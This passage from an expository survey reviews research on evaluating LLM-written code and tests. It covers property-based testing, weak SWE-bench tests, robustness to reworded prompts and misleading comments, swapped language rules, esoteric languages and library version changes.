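@given(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=1))
def test_average_in_range(values):
    assert min(values) <= average(values) <= max(values)
```

The two-line average function breaks this rule for [9007199254740993]. Division in Python gives a floating-point number, which cannot represent that value exactly, so the function returns 9007199254740992.0, which is less than the only number in the list. Few people would think to write this test case by hand.

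The test also never covers the empty list, because the setting `min_size=1` stops Hypothesis from generating one. Both the mean and the median satisfy the rule, so passing the test doesn't show that the program computes the average the user wanted.

*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka et al., 2025) compared property-based tests with example-based tests on 16 faulty programs, using Claude Sonnet 4 to write both. Each kind of test exposed 11 of the faults, and together they exposed 13.

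| Fault | Property-based tests | Example-based tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fibonacci function too slow for large n | Found | Missed |
| Dictionary check ignores keys after the second | Found | Missed |
| Two trailing spaces become one underscore instead of two | Missed | Found |
| Zero and negative numbers count as prime | Missed | Found |
| 2ⁿ modulo p is wrong for n = 0 and p = 1 | Missed | Missed |
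| Two faults that need very large whole numbers | Missed | Missed |
| Nine other faults | Found | Found |

At least two of these differences came from the ranges the model chose, not from the type of test. The Fibonacci function calls itself twice at each step. The example-based tests stopped at n = 35, which takes about 30 million calls and can finish within the 15-second limit. The property-based tests went up to 100, which would take more than 10²¹ calls. On the prime-number task, the property-based tests allowed only numbers from 1 upwards, so they could not reach the faulty cases. The example-based tests included 0, −1 and −7. Neither type of test tried numbers much above 1,000, so both missed the two faults with very large numbers.

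Combining the methods helped in two more cases than using either alone, but the experiment didn't test whether a second batch of the same kind of test would have done the same. The faults were in HumanEval's human-written reference solutions, so the study provides little evidence about which mistakes models make. Before counting, Tanaka and colleagues removed 7 of 146 property-based tests and 48 of 468 examples because they were incorrect. A user without a correct program to compare against would have had to work out which tests to trust.

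The 16 faults came from 21 reference solutions that failed HumanEval+. Tanaka and colleagues excluded the other five because the descriptions were too ambiguous to determine whether the programs were wrong. As with the average of an empty list, the request doesn't specify the right answer, so more tests can show that two programs disagree but not which one is correct.

### How well models find the failing input

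A model can get a test wrong by choosing an unhelpful input or predicting the wrong result. In *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators*, Li and Yuan (2024) checked model-written tests by running them on correct programs. About 84% of GPT-4's tests for HumanEval were right, compared with 58% for 39 hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. Most of the bad tests had a wrong expected result. Letting GPT-4 calculate the results in Python raised the share of correct tests for the LeetCode problems to 72%.

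In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) asked models only for inputs. Their benchmark, TestCase-Eval, has 500 problems from the contest site Codeforces, each with 200 wrong programs by human contestants. In one task, the model sees the problem and writes inputs that should expose as many wrong programs as possible. In the other, it sees one of the wrong programs and writes a single input to make it fail. The table shows the percentage of wrong programs exposed.

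| Task | Human experts | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input, program not shown | 56.2 | 50.8 | 45.3 |
| Twenty inputs, program not shown | 97.2 | 95.7 | 80.0 |
| One input for a program that is shown | 93.3 | 43.8 | 36.5 |

The experts did far better when they could read the faulty program, but the models did no better. The two tasks used different selections of programs, and there were only two experts, working on 20 problems, so the figures are rough, but the gap is large. Qwen3-32B, the best model on the second task, exposed 52.2% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 21.2% of those that ran too long and 22.3% of those that used too much memory. Exposing the last two kinds usually requires a very large input.

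Newer models are considerably better at this. In early 2026, Bansal and colleagues tested 12 of them on 173 faulty programs that models had written for contest problems. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. The model had to provide an input that triggered the fault and the correct result for that input. When told that the program had a bug, the models succeeded 61.3% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 26.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 79.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

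Since 2024, the main difficulty had also shifted to finding inputs that expose the fault. On average, 86.4% of the inputs were valid, but only 63.8% exposed the fault. Once a model had found such an input, it nearly always gave the right result for it too. A model's success at solving the underlying problems was a poor predictor of how many faults it exposed. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92.1% of the problems and exposed 68.8% of the faults, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 73.7% but exposed more faults.

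When the models first had to decide whether there was a bug, average success fell to 49.9%. These percentages match counts out of the 173 faulty programs, so they don't measure how often a model would report a bug in a correct program.

False alarms are a serious problem in larger projects. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write tests for 619 issues in real projects, then ran those tests on 82,579 patches (proposed code changes) produced by other agents. The official tests had already classified each patch as correct or incorrect. The last column of the table shows how often an agent's tests both reproduced the issue and classified every patch for that task correctly. All figures are percentages.

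| Model | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Whole task judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6 | 50.2 | 9.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7 | 62.2 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9 | 66.8 | 7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1 | 76.5 | 5.5 |

The last column makes the tests look worse than they are. With about 133 patches per task, a suite that had an independent 98% chance of classifying each patch correctly would get them all right only 7% of the time. The middle columns are more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests caught most of the incorrect patches but also rejected half of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's tests have a Youden's J of about 0.53, compared with 0.15 for the best reviewer in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. The two experiments used different programs, but this suggests that running a model's tests is a better check than asking a model for its opinion.

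Some of the false alarms came from edge cases that nobody had specified. In one task, users of the web server Caddy wanted to set several network addresses with the `default_bind` option. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that required an error if the option was empty, although neither the issue nor the official tests specified what should happen in that case. The test rejected a correct patch that handled an empty option differently.

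An agent that relies on its own tests can also come to accept more of its patches without becoming much more accurate. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which agents repaired code using model-written tests. At first, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed those tests, but 50 of them failed the hidden tests. After further rounds of revision, 251 passed and 64 of those failed the hidden tests. The revisions added 8 correct patches and 14 wrong ones to those the agent would have accepted. For GPT-4o, they added 9 correct patches and 13 wrong ones. Both are older models, and a newer one might do better.

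### Accepted repairs that turn out to be wrong

Developers write the tests behind SWE-bench to check their own fixes, so the tests can miss errors in other patches. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the plotting library seaborn. A curve-fitting function had to handle missing data in its two inputs, x and y, but the original test covered only the case where both had missing values. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately and stopped with an error if their lengths no longer matched, so it failed when only x had a gap. The patch could also pair the wrong values without raising an error, for example if x lacked its first value and y its second, because the lengths would still match.

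To find more such cases, Yu, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra tests and reviewed the cases in which an accepted patch behaved differently from the developers' own. They found weak tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On those tasks, 92 of 584 accepted patches (15.7%) were wrong. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because it excludes tasks whose tests seemed adequate. Separately, they fixed the software that reads the test logs, which had wrongly counted 79 patches as passing.

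*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that the benchmark skipped test files that the developers had not changed as part of the fix. According to Wu and colleagues, running all the developers' tests showed that 68 of 877 accepted patches were wrong. In newly generated tests, 260 of the 877 behaved differently from the developers' patch on some input, though this does not always mean they were wrong. People examined 77 of these 260 patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

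*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest correction. GPT-5 wrote tests for untested code near each fix, then plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and finally new tests to catch those patches. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading agents of late 2025. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The deliberately wrong patches helped much more than the extra coverage. The initial tests exposed faulty agent patches on 190 tasks, covering more code raised this to 198, and using the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251.

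| Added tests | Accepted patches checked | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost*, on the 26 tasks with weak tests | 584 | 92 (15.7%) |
| *UTBoost*, on the 30 leading agents | 11,041 | 105 (1.0%) |
| All developer tests | 877 | 68 (7.8%) |
| *SWE-ABS*, on the 30 leading agents | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |

The researchers examined 100 rejected patches and found a boundary or off-by-one error in only 7. Another 35 were incomplete fixes that handled the main case but overlooked others, and 47 had faulty logic.

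The rejected patches are probably not all incorrect, though Yu, Cao and colleagues describe them that way. On 53 tasks, their first set of new tests required details specific to the developers' patch, and the researchers had to correct those tests. Excluding these tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, about 15% of the total.

Even their main example is debatable. The issue is a request for Django to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The developers' patch converts the password to text first, but 25 accepted patches do not, so they fail if someone has entered it as a number. The issue, as the researchers summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords. A careful programmer might well convert them anyway, but it is also reasonable to expect a password to be text already. The 7.8% from the developers' own tests is less open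 to this objection, because those tests checked behaviour the developers had already chosen to protect.

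## Requests and code reworded without a change of meaning

"Return the average of a list", "Compute the average of a list" and "Retrun the average of a list" are requests for the same function. All three also leave open whether the user wants the mean or the median, so a model should do equally well on each. In this section, robustness means that the resulting program behaves the same way when a request is reworded without a change of meaning.

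Making a request ambiguous enlarges its set of plausible readings, which Yang and colleagues write as I(R). Even a perfect programmer could therefore lose points on the ambiguous rewrites in Orchid. Rewording a request without changing its meaning leaves I(R) unchanged, so any real drop in score is due to the model.

It is not always clear whether a rewording changes the meaning of a request. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaced words with dictionary synonyms. One request asks for "all words which are at least 4 characters long in a string", and the altered version asks for words "which equal at least 4 character long in a chain". Someone who guesses that synonyms were substituted can work out the original. But "string" names a data type, while a chain could be any series of linked items, so a program that expects a list is not obviously wrong.

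### What ReCode alters

ReCode applies more than 30 alterations to the problems in HumanEval and MBPP. They fall into four groups.

| Altered part | Examples |
|---|---|
| Docstring | Typos, random capitals, synonyms, a different tense, translation into German and back |
| Function name | `find_char_long` becomes `findCharLong`, `finf_char_long` or `discover_char_long` |
| Code syntax | `a<b` becomes `b>a`, a `for` loop becomes a `while` loop, a variable gets a new name, or dead code (lines that never run) appears |
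| Code format | Extra blank lines, tabs instead of spaces, a long line split in two |

For changes to syntax and format, the model receives the first half of the reference solution and has to complete it. To count as robust, the completed code must behave the same after the change, but its text may have to differ. For example, if the first half now calls a variable `b` instead of `i`, the second half must do so too.

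Five people who knew Python compared 150 altered prompts with their originals. For 90% of the pairs, at least three of the five judged that the meaning was exactly the same. They rated the altered prompts less natural, at 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.92 for the originals, mostly because of the typos.

Some rewordings make the request clearer. One MBPP problem asks whether all the numbers in a list "are different from each other are not". Translation into another language and back turned this into "see if all numbers differ from each other". InCoder-6B, a model from 2022, solved the original but got the clearer version backwards, returning `True` for lists with repeats. It may have seen the original wording in training.

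### Average and worst-case scores

Suppose a model gets five altered versions of "Return the mean of a list of numbers" and writes one program for each.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrun the mean of a lsit of numbers | Pass |
| ReturN the mEan of a list of nuMbers | Pass |
| Return the arithmetic mean of a list of numbers | Pass |
| Given a list of numbers, return their mean | Fail |
| Return the mean of a list ofnumbers | Pass |

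The model's average score on this task is 80%, but its worst-case score is 0, because Wang and colleagues count a task as solved only if the model solves every version. They use three metrics, which are simplest with one program per version:

- Robust pass is the share of tasks on which all the altered versions succeed.
- Robust drop is the relative loss from the ordinary score, (pass − robust pass) / pass.
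- Robust relative is the share of tasks whose result changes in either direction. It counts tasks that the model solved originally but failed in at least one altered version, plus tasks that it failed originally but solved in at least one.

Suppose a model solves eight of ten tasks in their original wording, and each task is then reworded in five ways. The model solves all five versions of five of those eight tasks and four versions of each of the other three. It also solves one version of one task it originally failed, but no version of the other. It therefore solves 38 of the 50 altered requests, or 76%, which is barely below the original 80%. Robust pass, however, is only 50%, robust drop is 37.5%, and robust relative is 40%.

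Wang and colleagues number the n programs for each version and count the numbers for which the program passes in every version. With five versions, for instance, number 3 counts if program 3 passes in all five. This count replaces c in the formula for pass@k.

Randomness alone lowers worst-case scores, which is a serious weakness. Suppose the wording makes no difference and the model solves a task with probability 0.9 on every attempt. The chance that it solves all five versions is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the robust drop is still 34%. Wang and colleagues avoided random draws by always taking the most probable next token. This helps, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, an extra space can still change which one the model picks. A fairer baseline would be the worst of five sampled runs on the unaltered request.

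In *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini translate 50 files from C to Rust. They then repeated the translation with 51 kinds of change to the C code that preserved its behaviour, such as new variable names or comments with typos. Most changes had little effect. The clearest exception was a rewrite in which a language model moved blocks of code into separate functions.

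Weiss and colleagues also drew 10,000 random sets of 20 versions each. When the model could correct its mistakes after feedback, the mean pass@5 was almost the same as for the original code, but the worst and best cases in each set were far apart, as they would be by chance. Choosing the best result for each file raised pass@5 by up to 9% over the unaltered code, and Weiss and colleagues suggest using altered code to get more varied answers. But choosing the best of 20 versions takes many more attempts, so repeating the original prompt as often might work just as well.

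### Dead code and robust training

The largest model in the ReCode experiments was CodeGen-16B, from 2022. The table shows the results for its Python version, in per cent.

| Altered part | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, worst case | MBPP, original | MBPP, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 30.5 | 12.8 | 40.7 | 16.3 |
| Function name | 30.5 | 21.3 | 40.7 | 27.9 |
| Code syntax | 54.9 | 15.9 | 57.1 | 3.8 |
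| Code format | 54.9 | 35.4 | 57.1 | 40.3 |

These worst cases are strict because, to count as robust to changes in the docstring, the model had to solve all 50 altered versions of a task, five for each of ten alterations. If each version had an independent 1% chance of accidentally changing the meaning, 39% of tasks would include at least one such version. The docstring figures are therefore poor evidence of how often a typo or a paraphrase would trouble a user, even for a model of that time.

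Wang and colleagues concluded that models were most sensitive to changes in syntax. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) later showed in *CodeFort* that dead code caused most of this sensitivity. They tested the smaller CodeGen-6B after further training on ordinary code. It solved about 54% of the half-finished functions in their original form. With dead code inserted, its worst-case score over ten versions was 3.3%. Random variable names lowered the score to 37.1%, while swapped loops, swapped operands and more natural variable names left it at 49% to 52%.

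In one of their examples, the model had to complete a function that checks whether all items in a list are different:

```python
if len(data) == len(set(data)):
    if False:
        return True
```

The inner condition is never true, so the function still needs to return `True` when the lengths match. The model apparently treated the unreachable line as if it would run and continued with `return False`.

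Zhang and colleagues then tried to remove this weakness through training. They altered a quarter of the training examples with ReCode's alterations. Training on such text could teach a model to write typos and dead code, so they kept the unnatural tokens in the input but did not train the model to predict them. They also paired each altered example with its original and trained the model to make similar predictions wherever the two texts matched.

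The baseline below is a copy of CodeGen-6B that had the same amount of further training on unaltered code. The figures are worst-case scores, in per cent, over ten versions.

| Alteration | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 3.3 | 41.2 |
| Extra blank lines | 39.7 | 48.6 |
| Synonyms in the docstring | 22.1 | 25.1 |
| `for` and `while` loops swapped | 50.4 | 50.8 |
| Typos in the function name | 29.9 | 28.8 |
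| Random variable names | 37.1 | 36.0 |

Averaged over ReCode's four groups, the worst-case score rose from 20.2% to 29.6%, and about two thirds of that gain came from the syntax group. Scores on unaltered requests fell slightly, from 47.3% to 45.5%. Including altered examples accounted for most of the benefit, raising the worst-case average to 28.1% on its own.

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on the same types of alteration, so it is unknown whether the gain carries over to other types. They expect it to extend to other benchmarks, but that would not show that it extends to other alterations. It may not, since the model did no better on renamed variables even after training on them. A direct test would leave dead code out of the training examples and then check whether the model had become less sensitive to it.

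### Typos, misleading comments and names in newer models

*Brittlebench* (2026) reports that word-level changes to HumanEval prompts caused a near-total collapse in scores, mainly because models copied the altered words into their code, which then didn't run. A program can fail this way even if the model interpreted the request correctly. ReCode reduced this risk by leaving the names of functions, variables and data types in the docstring unchanged. An agent that runs its own code would detect many of these errors, so the collapse probably overstates the harm that typos do in practice.

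There is better evidence about misleading text inside code. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to predict the output of short programs. This tests whether a model can follow code rather than write it, but the correct answer is always known. Some tests changed the programs' structure with neutral names, convoluted conditions and dead code. Others inserted false comments, false messages in print statements, and plausible but wrong hints about the result.

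The table shows results on 479 questions about programs from LeetCode. The first row gives the percentage score on unaltered programs, and the other rows give the change from that score in percentage points. GPT-4o had to answer immediately, while the other two models reasoned first.

| Alteration | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| All structural changes together | −18.3 | −1.3 | −0.2 |
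| False comments | −18.8 | −2.7 | −5.6 |
| False print messages | −15.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Wrong hint about the result | −17.2 | −0.6 | −28.4 |

Dead code and convoluted structure, which sharply lowered models' scores in 2022, had little effect on reasoning models. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, false comments lowered its score by 6.9 points instead of 18.8. Telling it to ignore comments without letting it reason made almost no difference, with scores of 45.7% and 45.9%.

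Replacing all names with neutral ones such as `Var_1` also lowered the scores of 17 models without built-in reasoning by an average of 8.2 points on the LeetCode programs. On another set of 800 programs, where every function was already called `f`, their scores fell by only 2.4 points. The models evidently used names as clues to what the code did, as human readers do. This usually helps, but it becomes a problem when a name is misleading.

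Wrong hints still lowered o3-mini's score, by 19.6 points at low reasoning effort and by more when it reasoned longer. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, lost only about 1 point but sometimes got stuck. In one case, it calculated the right output, but the conflicting hint led it to repeat the calculation until it produced only "Hmm", more than 12,000 times. Such extreme cases occurred in 4 of the 479 tasks.

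False comments harmed the reasoning models much less. They lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 2.7 points and o3-mini's by 5.6, compared with 18.8 for GPT-4o when it had to answer immediately. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

A model predicting a program's output can rely on the code whenever a comment conflicts with it. Writing or repairing code in a real project is harder in this respect, because the comment may state what the developer intended and the code may contain the bug. A model that had learned to ignore comments would do well on Lam and colleagues' questions but miss the evidence it needed for a repair.

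### Old tasks in new stories

A more thorough rewording keeps the algorithm but changes the scenario in which the problem is set. Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025), in *DyCodeEval*, used this to test whether models had memorised benchmark problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed a setting, such as banking or health care, gave each program input a role in it, and rewrote the problem to fit. It then compared the new version with the original request and solution, and rejected versions that didn't match. In a manually checked sample, 95% of the rewritten problems were consistent with the originals.

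In the paper's example, the original task is to split a text into words separated by commas or spaces. In the new version, a developer processing social media posts for a recommendation system needs a function that splits the text "while preserving each distinct word". A programmer could reasonably take "distinct" to mean that repeated words should appear only once, which was not part of the original task. The paper presents this problem as a successful rewrite, so changing the story can introduce an ambiguity that the checks miss.

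To test the method, Chen, Pusarla and Ray trained small models on the benchmark problems. Their metric, DyPass@k, is calculated like pass@k, except that each program answers a different retelling of the problem. Training taught Llama-3.2-3B to recognise the problems but made it slightly worse at solving them. Its pass@3 on the original problems rose from 35% to 88%, while its DyPass@3 on the retold ones fell from 31% to 24%.

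Six models without this deliberate training also scored 4 to 11 points lower at k = 3 on the retold problems. Memorisation could explain part of this, since HumanEval and MBPP had been public for years. The new stories are also longer, and Chen, Pusarla and Ray acknowledge that some contain too much information, which could confuse a reader. An inconsistency rate of 5% is too low to explain the larger losses, such as CodeLlama-13B's fall from 48% to 37%, a relative decline of 23%.

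Researchers can rewrite whole repositories in a similar way. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) describes how to apply a series of small changes to every file except the tests, so that the tests can still score the agent's work. Each change has to be chosen carefully to preserve behaviour exactly. For example, swapping the two sides of a `+` is safe for whole numbers, but for text it turns "ab" into "ba".

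Familiarity still helps the coding agents of 2026. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports that agents did worse on SWE-bench Verified after the researchers removed familiar cues from the repositories. The agents also spent much more effort exploring the code and finding the right place to edit. On newer tasks from the SWE-rebench benchmark, the same kinds of change did not lower pass@1. If the changes had only made the code harder to work with, scores should have fallen there too. Part of an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified therefore seems to depend on recognising well-known projects, an advantage it would not have in a company's private code.

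## Unfamiliar languages, libraries and conventions

A company's private code may use a language, library or convention that was rare in the model's training data. To measure how much this affects performance, researchers need out-of-distribution tasks, meaning tasks unlike those in the training data. For most current models, they can't prove that a task meets this condition because the developers keep the training data secret.

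Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence of what a model has seen, and the simplest is how rare a language is. If GitHub has hundreds of thousands of Python projects and a few dozen in some other language, a model has almost certainly seen far more Python, though it may still have seen some of the other language. Languages are also often rare because they are hard to use, so a low score may reflect the language's difficulty rather than the model's unfamiliarity with it.

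A problem's publication date is stronger evidence of whether a model has seen it. A problem published after the model's training cutoff, the date when collection of its training data ended, can't have been in that data. However, a new problem can closely resemble an old one, and a later stage of training may use data newer than the stated cutoff.

Researchers can also change a rule, for example by telling the model that `+` means subtraction. Hardly any published code follows such a rule, so a model that repeats the usual answer will be wrong. A failure suggests the model relied on the usual meaning, unless the altered task is harder in itself. The test doesn't measure how often the problem would arise in practice, since few programmers redefine `+`.

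### Changed rules

Python lets programmers reassign the names of built-in functions. Normally `len` measures the length of a list and `print` displays a value, but the first line of this program swaps them:

```python
len, print = print, len

def show_length(items):
    len(print(items))
```

If `items` is the list `[4, 7]`, `print(items)` now returns its length, 2, and `len(print(items))` displays that number. The usual code, `print(len(items))`, now fails. The inner call displays the whole list and returns `None`, Python's empty value. The outer call then causes an error because `None` has no length.

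In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 functions from 559 GitHub repositories and added a line before each that swapped two of the built-in functions it used. They then compared the probabilities a model assigned to the original code, which was now wrong, and to a version with the names swapped to match. Every model assigned the wrong version a higher probability every time. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, larger models tended to favor it more strongly.

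Random guessing would have scored 50%, so a score of 0% means the models consistently applied the usual meanings. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also showed both versions to chat models and asked them to pick the correct one. Two Claude models were right 10% to 18% of the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time.

An agent that ran the usual code for `show_length` would see the error and could correct it. If the first line had swapped `min` and `max` instead, the usual code would often run without an error but give a wrong result.

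In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues made a milder change by inventing ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In Python, `values[len(values) // 2]` returns the middle item of [2, 3, 10], which is 3. In ThonPy, it returns the first item, 2, without raising an error.

The researchers tested models on HumanEval problems under this rule. They also gave the models much simpler cases, such as picking one item from a list, to check whether they had understood the rule. Programming was one of 11 kinds of task, which also included arithmetic in base 9 and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 consistently did worse under the changed rules, although the models still did better than chance on most tasks.

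Indexing from 1 is not obviously harder than indexing from 0, since MATLAB and R both do it, but other changes of convention can add a difficulty of their own. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) argues that models may do badly on letter puzzles with a reordered alphabet because they have trouble counting positions, not because they can't reason by analogy.

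All the models in those two programming experiments date from 2023 or earlier. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on newer models in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave each model a program in a small C-like language and formal rules for how the language works, then asked for the final values of the variables.

In one variant, familiar operators swapped meanings, so `+` subtracted and `<` meant "greater than". In another, symbols from the little-known Caucasian Albanian script replaced the operators and keywords, and models could learn their meanings only from the supplied rules. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 162 short programs.

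| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, told to reason in steps | 65 | 3 | 27 |
| QwQ-32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Performance fell much more with the swap than with the new symbols for four of the five models. If the swap were hard only because it changed the rules, the new symbols should have caused at least as much trouble, because a model has to look up every one of them. The usual meanings therefore seem to have interfered. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no trouble with either change.

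How the rules were written also affected scores. When Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the swapped rules in a different formal system with coarser steps, QwQ-32B scored 71% instead of 7%.

Longer programs were much harder even for the best models. On machine-generated programs with a median of 794 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69% to 39% with swapped meanings and 47% with new symbols. GPT-5 mini fell from 55% to 17% and 23%, respectively. The models had to work through these programs without running them, which a coding agent would seldom need to do. They also wrote no code, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about code generation. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) uses similar changes to test whether models can predict if a program is valid and, if not, which rule it breaks.

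### Esoteric languages, with and without tools

Programmers have invented many languages as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck, one of the best known, has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their values one step at a time. This program displays the letter A:

```
++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.
```

The program sets the first cell to 8 and uses it to count eight rounds of a loop that adds 8 to the second cell each time. It then adds 1 to the second cell to reach 65, the code for A, and prints the letter. In Python, `print("A")` does the same.

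*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 short problems in Brainfuck and four other esoteric languages. The problems range from adding two numbers to classical algorithms, and a program must pass all six of a problem's tests. In Python and JavaScript, the best models solved all 80. For the esoteric languages, each prompt included the full documentation, but the models couldn't run code themselves. In one setting, the researchers ran the code and returned the results, giving the model up to five attempts.

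Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, then gave the same problems to agents. The agents could edit files and run code without limit, and they kept their files from one problem to the next. They could submit each program to the hidden tests up to three times, and each submission returned only the number of tests passed.

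Both experiments included GPT-5.4 at its extra-high reasoning setting. For each language, the table shows the number of public GitHub projects tagged with it and the percentage of problems the model solved.

| Language | GitHub projects | One answer | Up to five attempts | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 98.8 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 100 |
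| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100 |

Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores in their experiment mainly to scarce training data. All these languages are rare compared with Python, which has about 685,000 projects, but among the four, rarity doesn't predict the scores. Whitespace has more projects than Befunge-98, yet without tools GPT-5.4 solved nothing in Whitespace and did best in Befunge-98.

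The languages also differ in how easy they are to write. A Whitespace program consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and the models often made theirs invalid by including visible characters. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4's programs more often ran but gave wrong results, for example because they used the wrong memory cell.

Sharma and Chopra answer the objection about difficulty by noting that models can solve olympiad mathematics. This isn't convincing, because a model can be good at proofs and still lose track of its position among thousands of plus signs. They acknowledge that a proper test would compare models trained on different amounts of an invented language.

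GPT-5.4 seems to have struggled mainly to write a long, exact program without being able to build and test it in pieces. The agent results are the best evidence that a lack of knowledge was not its main problem. Without tools, the model scored between 0% and 11.2%, even though it had the documentation and could solve the same problems in Python. With tools, the same model solved nearly everything, so better training data can't explain the difference.

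The agent's most effective method in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 was to write a Python program that generated the code, so that Python could keep track of the memory cells. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and nothing in the prompt suggested it. On one Brainfuck problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character program directly, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced a 24,500-character program that passed.

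When the researchers banned generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus solved 27 instead of 64. Even without generators, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the problems as an agent, compared with 6.2% in five attempts without tools. GPT-5.4 did about as well when it wrote the generators in JavaScript or Rust as when it wrote them in Python.

Tools helped weaker models much less. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 5% of the Brainfuck problems as an agent, and more test runs hardly changed that. To find out what the weaker agents lacked, Sharma and colleagues gave them either written advice based on the stronger agents' work, or the same advice with Python helper code. The helper code contained general tools for building programs but no solutions. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems each agent solved.

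| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use a generator but evidently had trouble building one, even when they knew about the method. Haiku couldn't even use the helper code. For a company with its own language, a small library of working tools may therefore help a mid-level model more than a longer guide would.

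Most company languages are also much closer to ordinary ones than Brainfuck is, which should make examples more useful. In Sharma and Chopra's experiment, three solved examples raised accuracy by an average of only 0.8 points, but they cite an earlier study in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a language derived from Python.

### Library versions

Code in a familiar language can still use unfamiliar libraries, and libraries change often. In version 1.5 of pandas, a Python library for working with tables, `table.append(row)` adds a row. Version 2.0 removed this function, so the same code crashes. Other changes cause no error. Version 0.22 of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, raised the default number of trees in a random forest from 10 to 100. Code that relies on the default runs before and after the change but can give different predictions.

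*GitChameleon* (2024) tests whether models can write code for a specified version of a library. It has 116 Python problems and scores the code by running it. Most of the versions date from 2021 to 2023, and the researchers focused on versions that the models had seen in training. A model may therefore fail a pandas problem, for example, by writing code for the wrong version even though its training data covered both.

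*GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) keeps this approach and often requires code for an older version. Two related benchmarks it lists, CodeUpdateEval and JavaVersionGenBench, give the model working code to update for a newer version. This can be easier because the old code shows what the program should do. Another, LLM-Deprecated-API, only compares text, so it can mark a correct program wrong if it solves the problem differently.

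None of these designs guarantees that the library change is new to the model. CodeUpdateArena comes closer by inventing changes, much as Wu, Qiu and colleagues invented ThonPy. A model then has to rely on the request for information about the change.

If a library has renamed a function since the training cutoff, a model can't work out the new name by reasoning alone. It needs documentation or a chance to run its code, and which of these helps depends on the change. For the missing pandas function, the error message identifies the problem. The random forest code raises no error, so the model would have to read the release notes or check the default.

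Testing a model on the same problems with documentation, with code execution, with both and with neither would help separate the causes of failure. If the model succeeds when given the right page of documentation, it probably lacked the information before. If it still fails, it must have had trouble finding the information on the page or applying it.

### New problems and remembered solutions

Even in a familiar language with familiar libraries, a model may do well on a problem only because it saw the solution in training. LiveCodeBench, the source of the contest problems in *ClarifyCodeBench*, regularly adds new problems so that researchers can test models on ones published after their training cutoff. Each batch stops being useful for this once newer models train on data that includes it.

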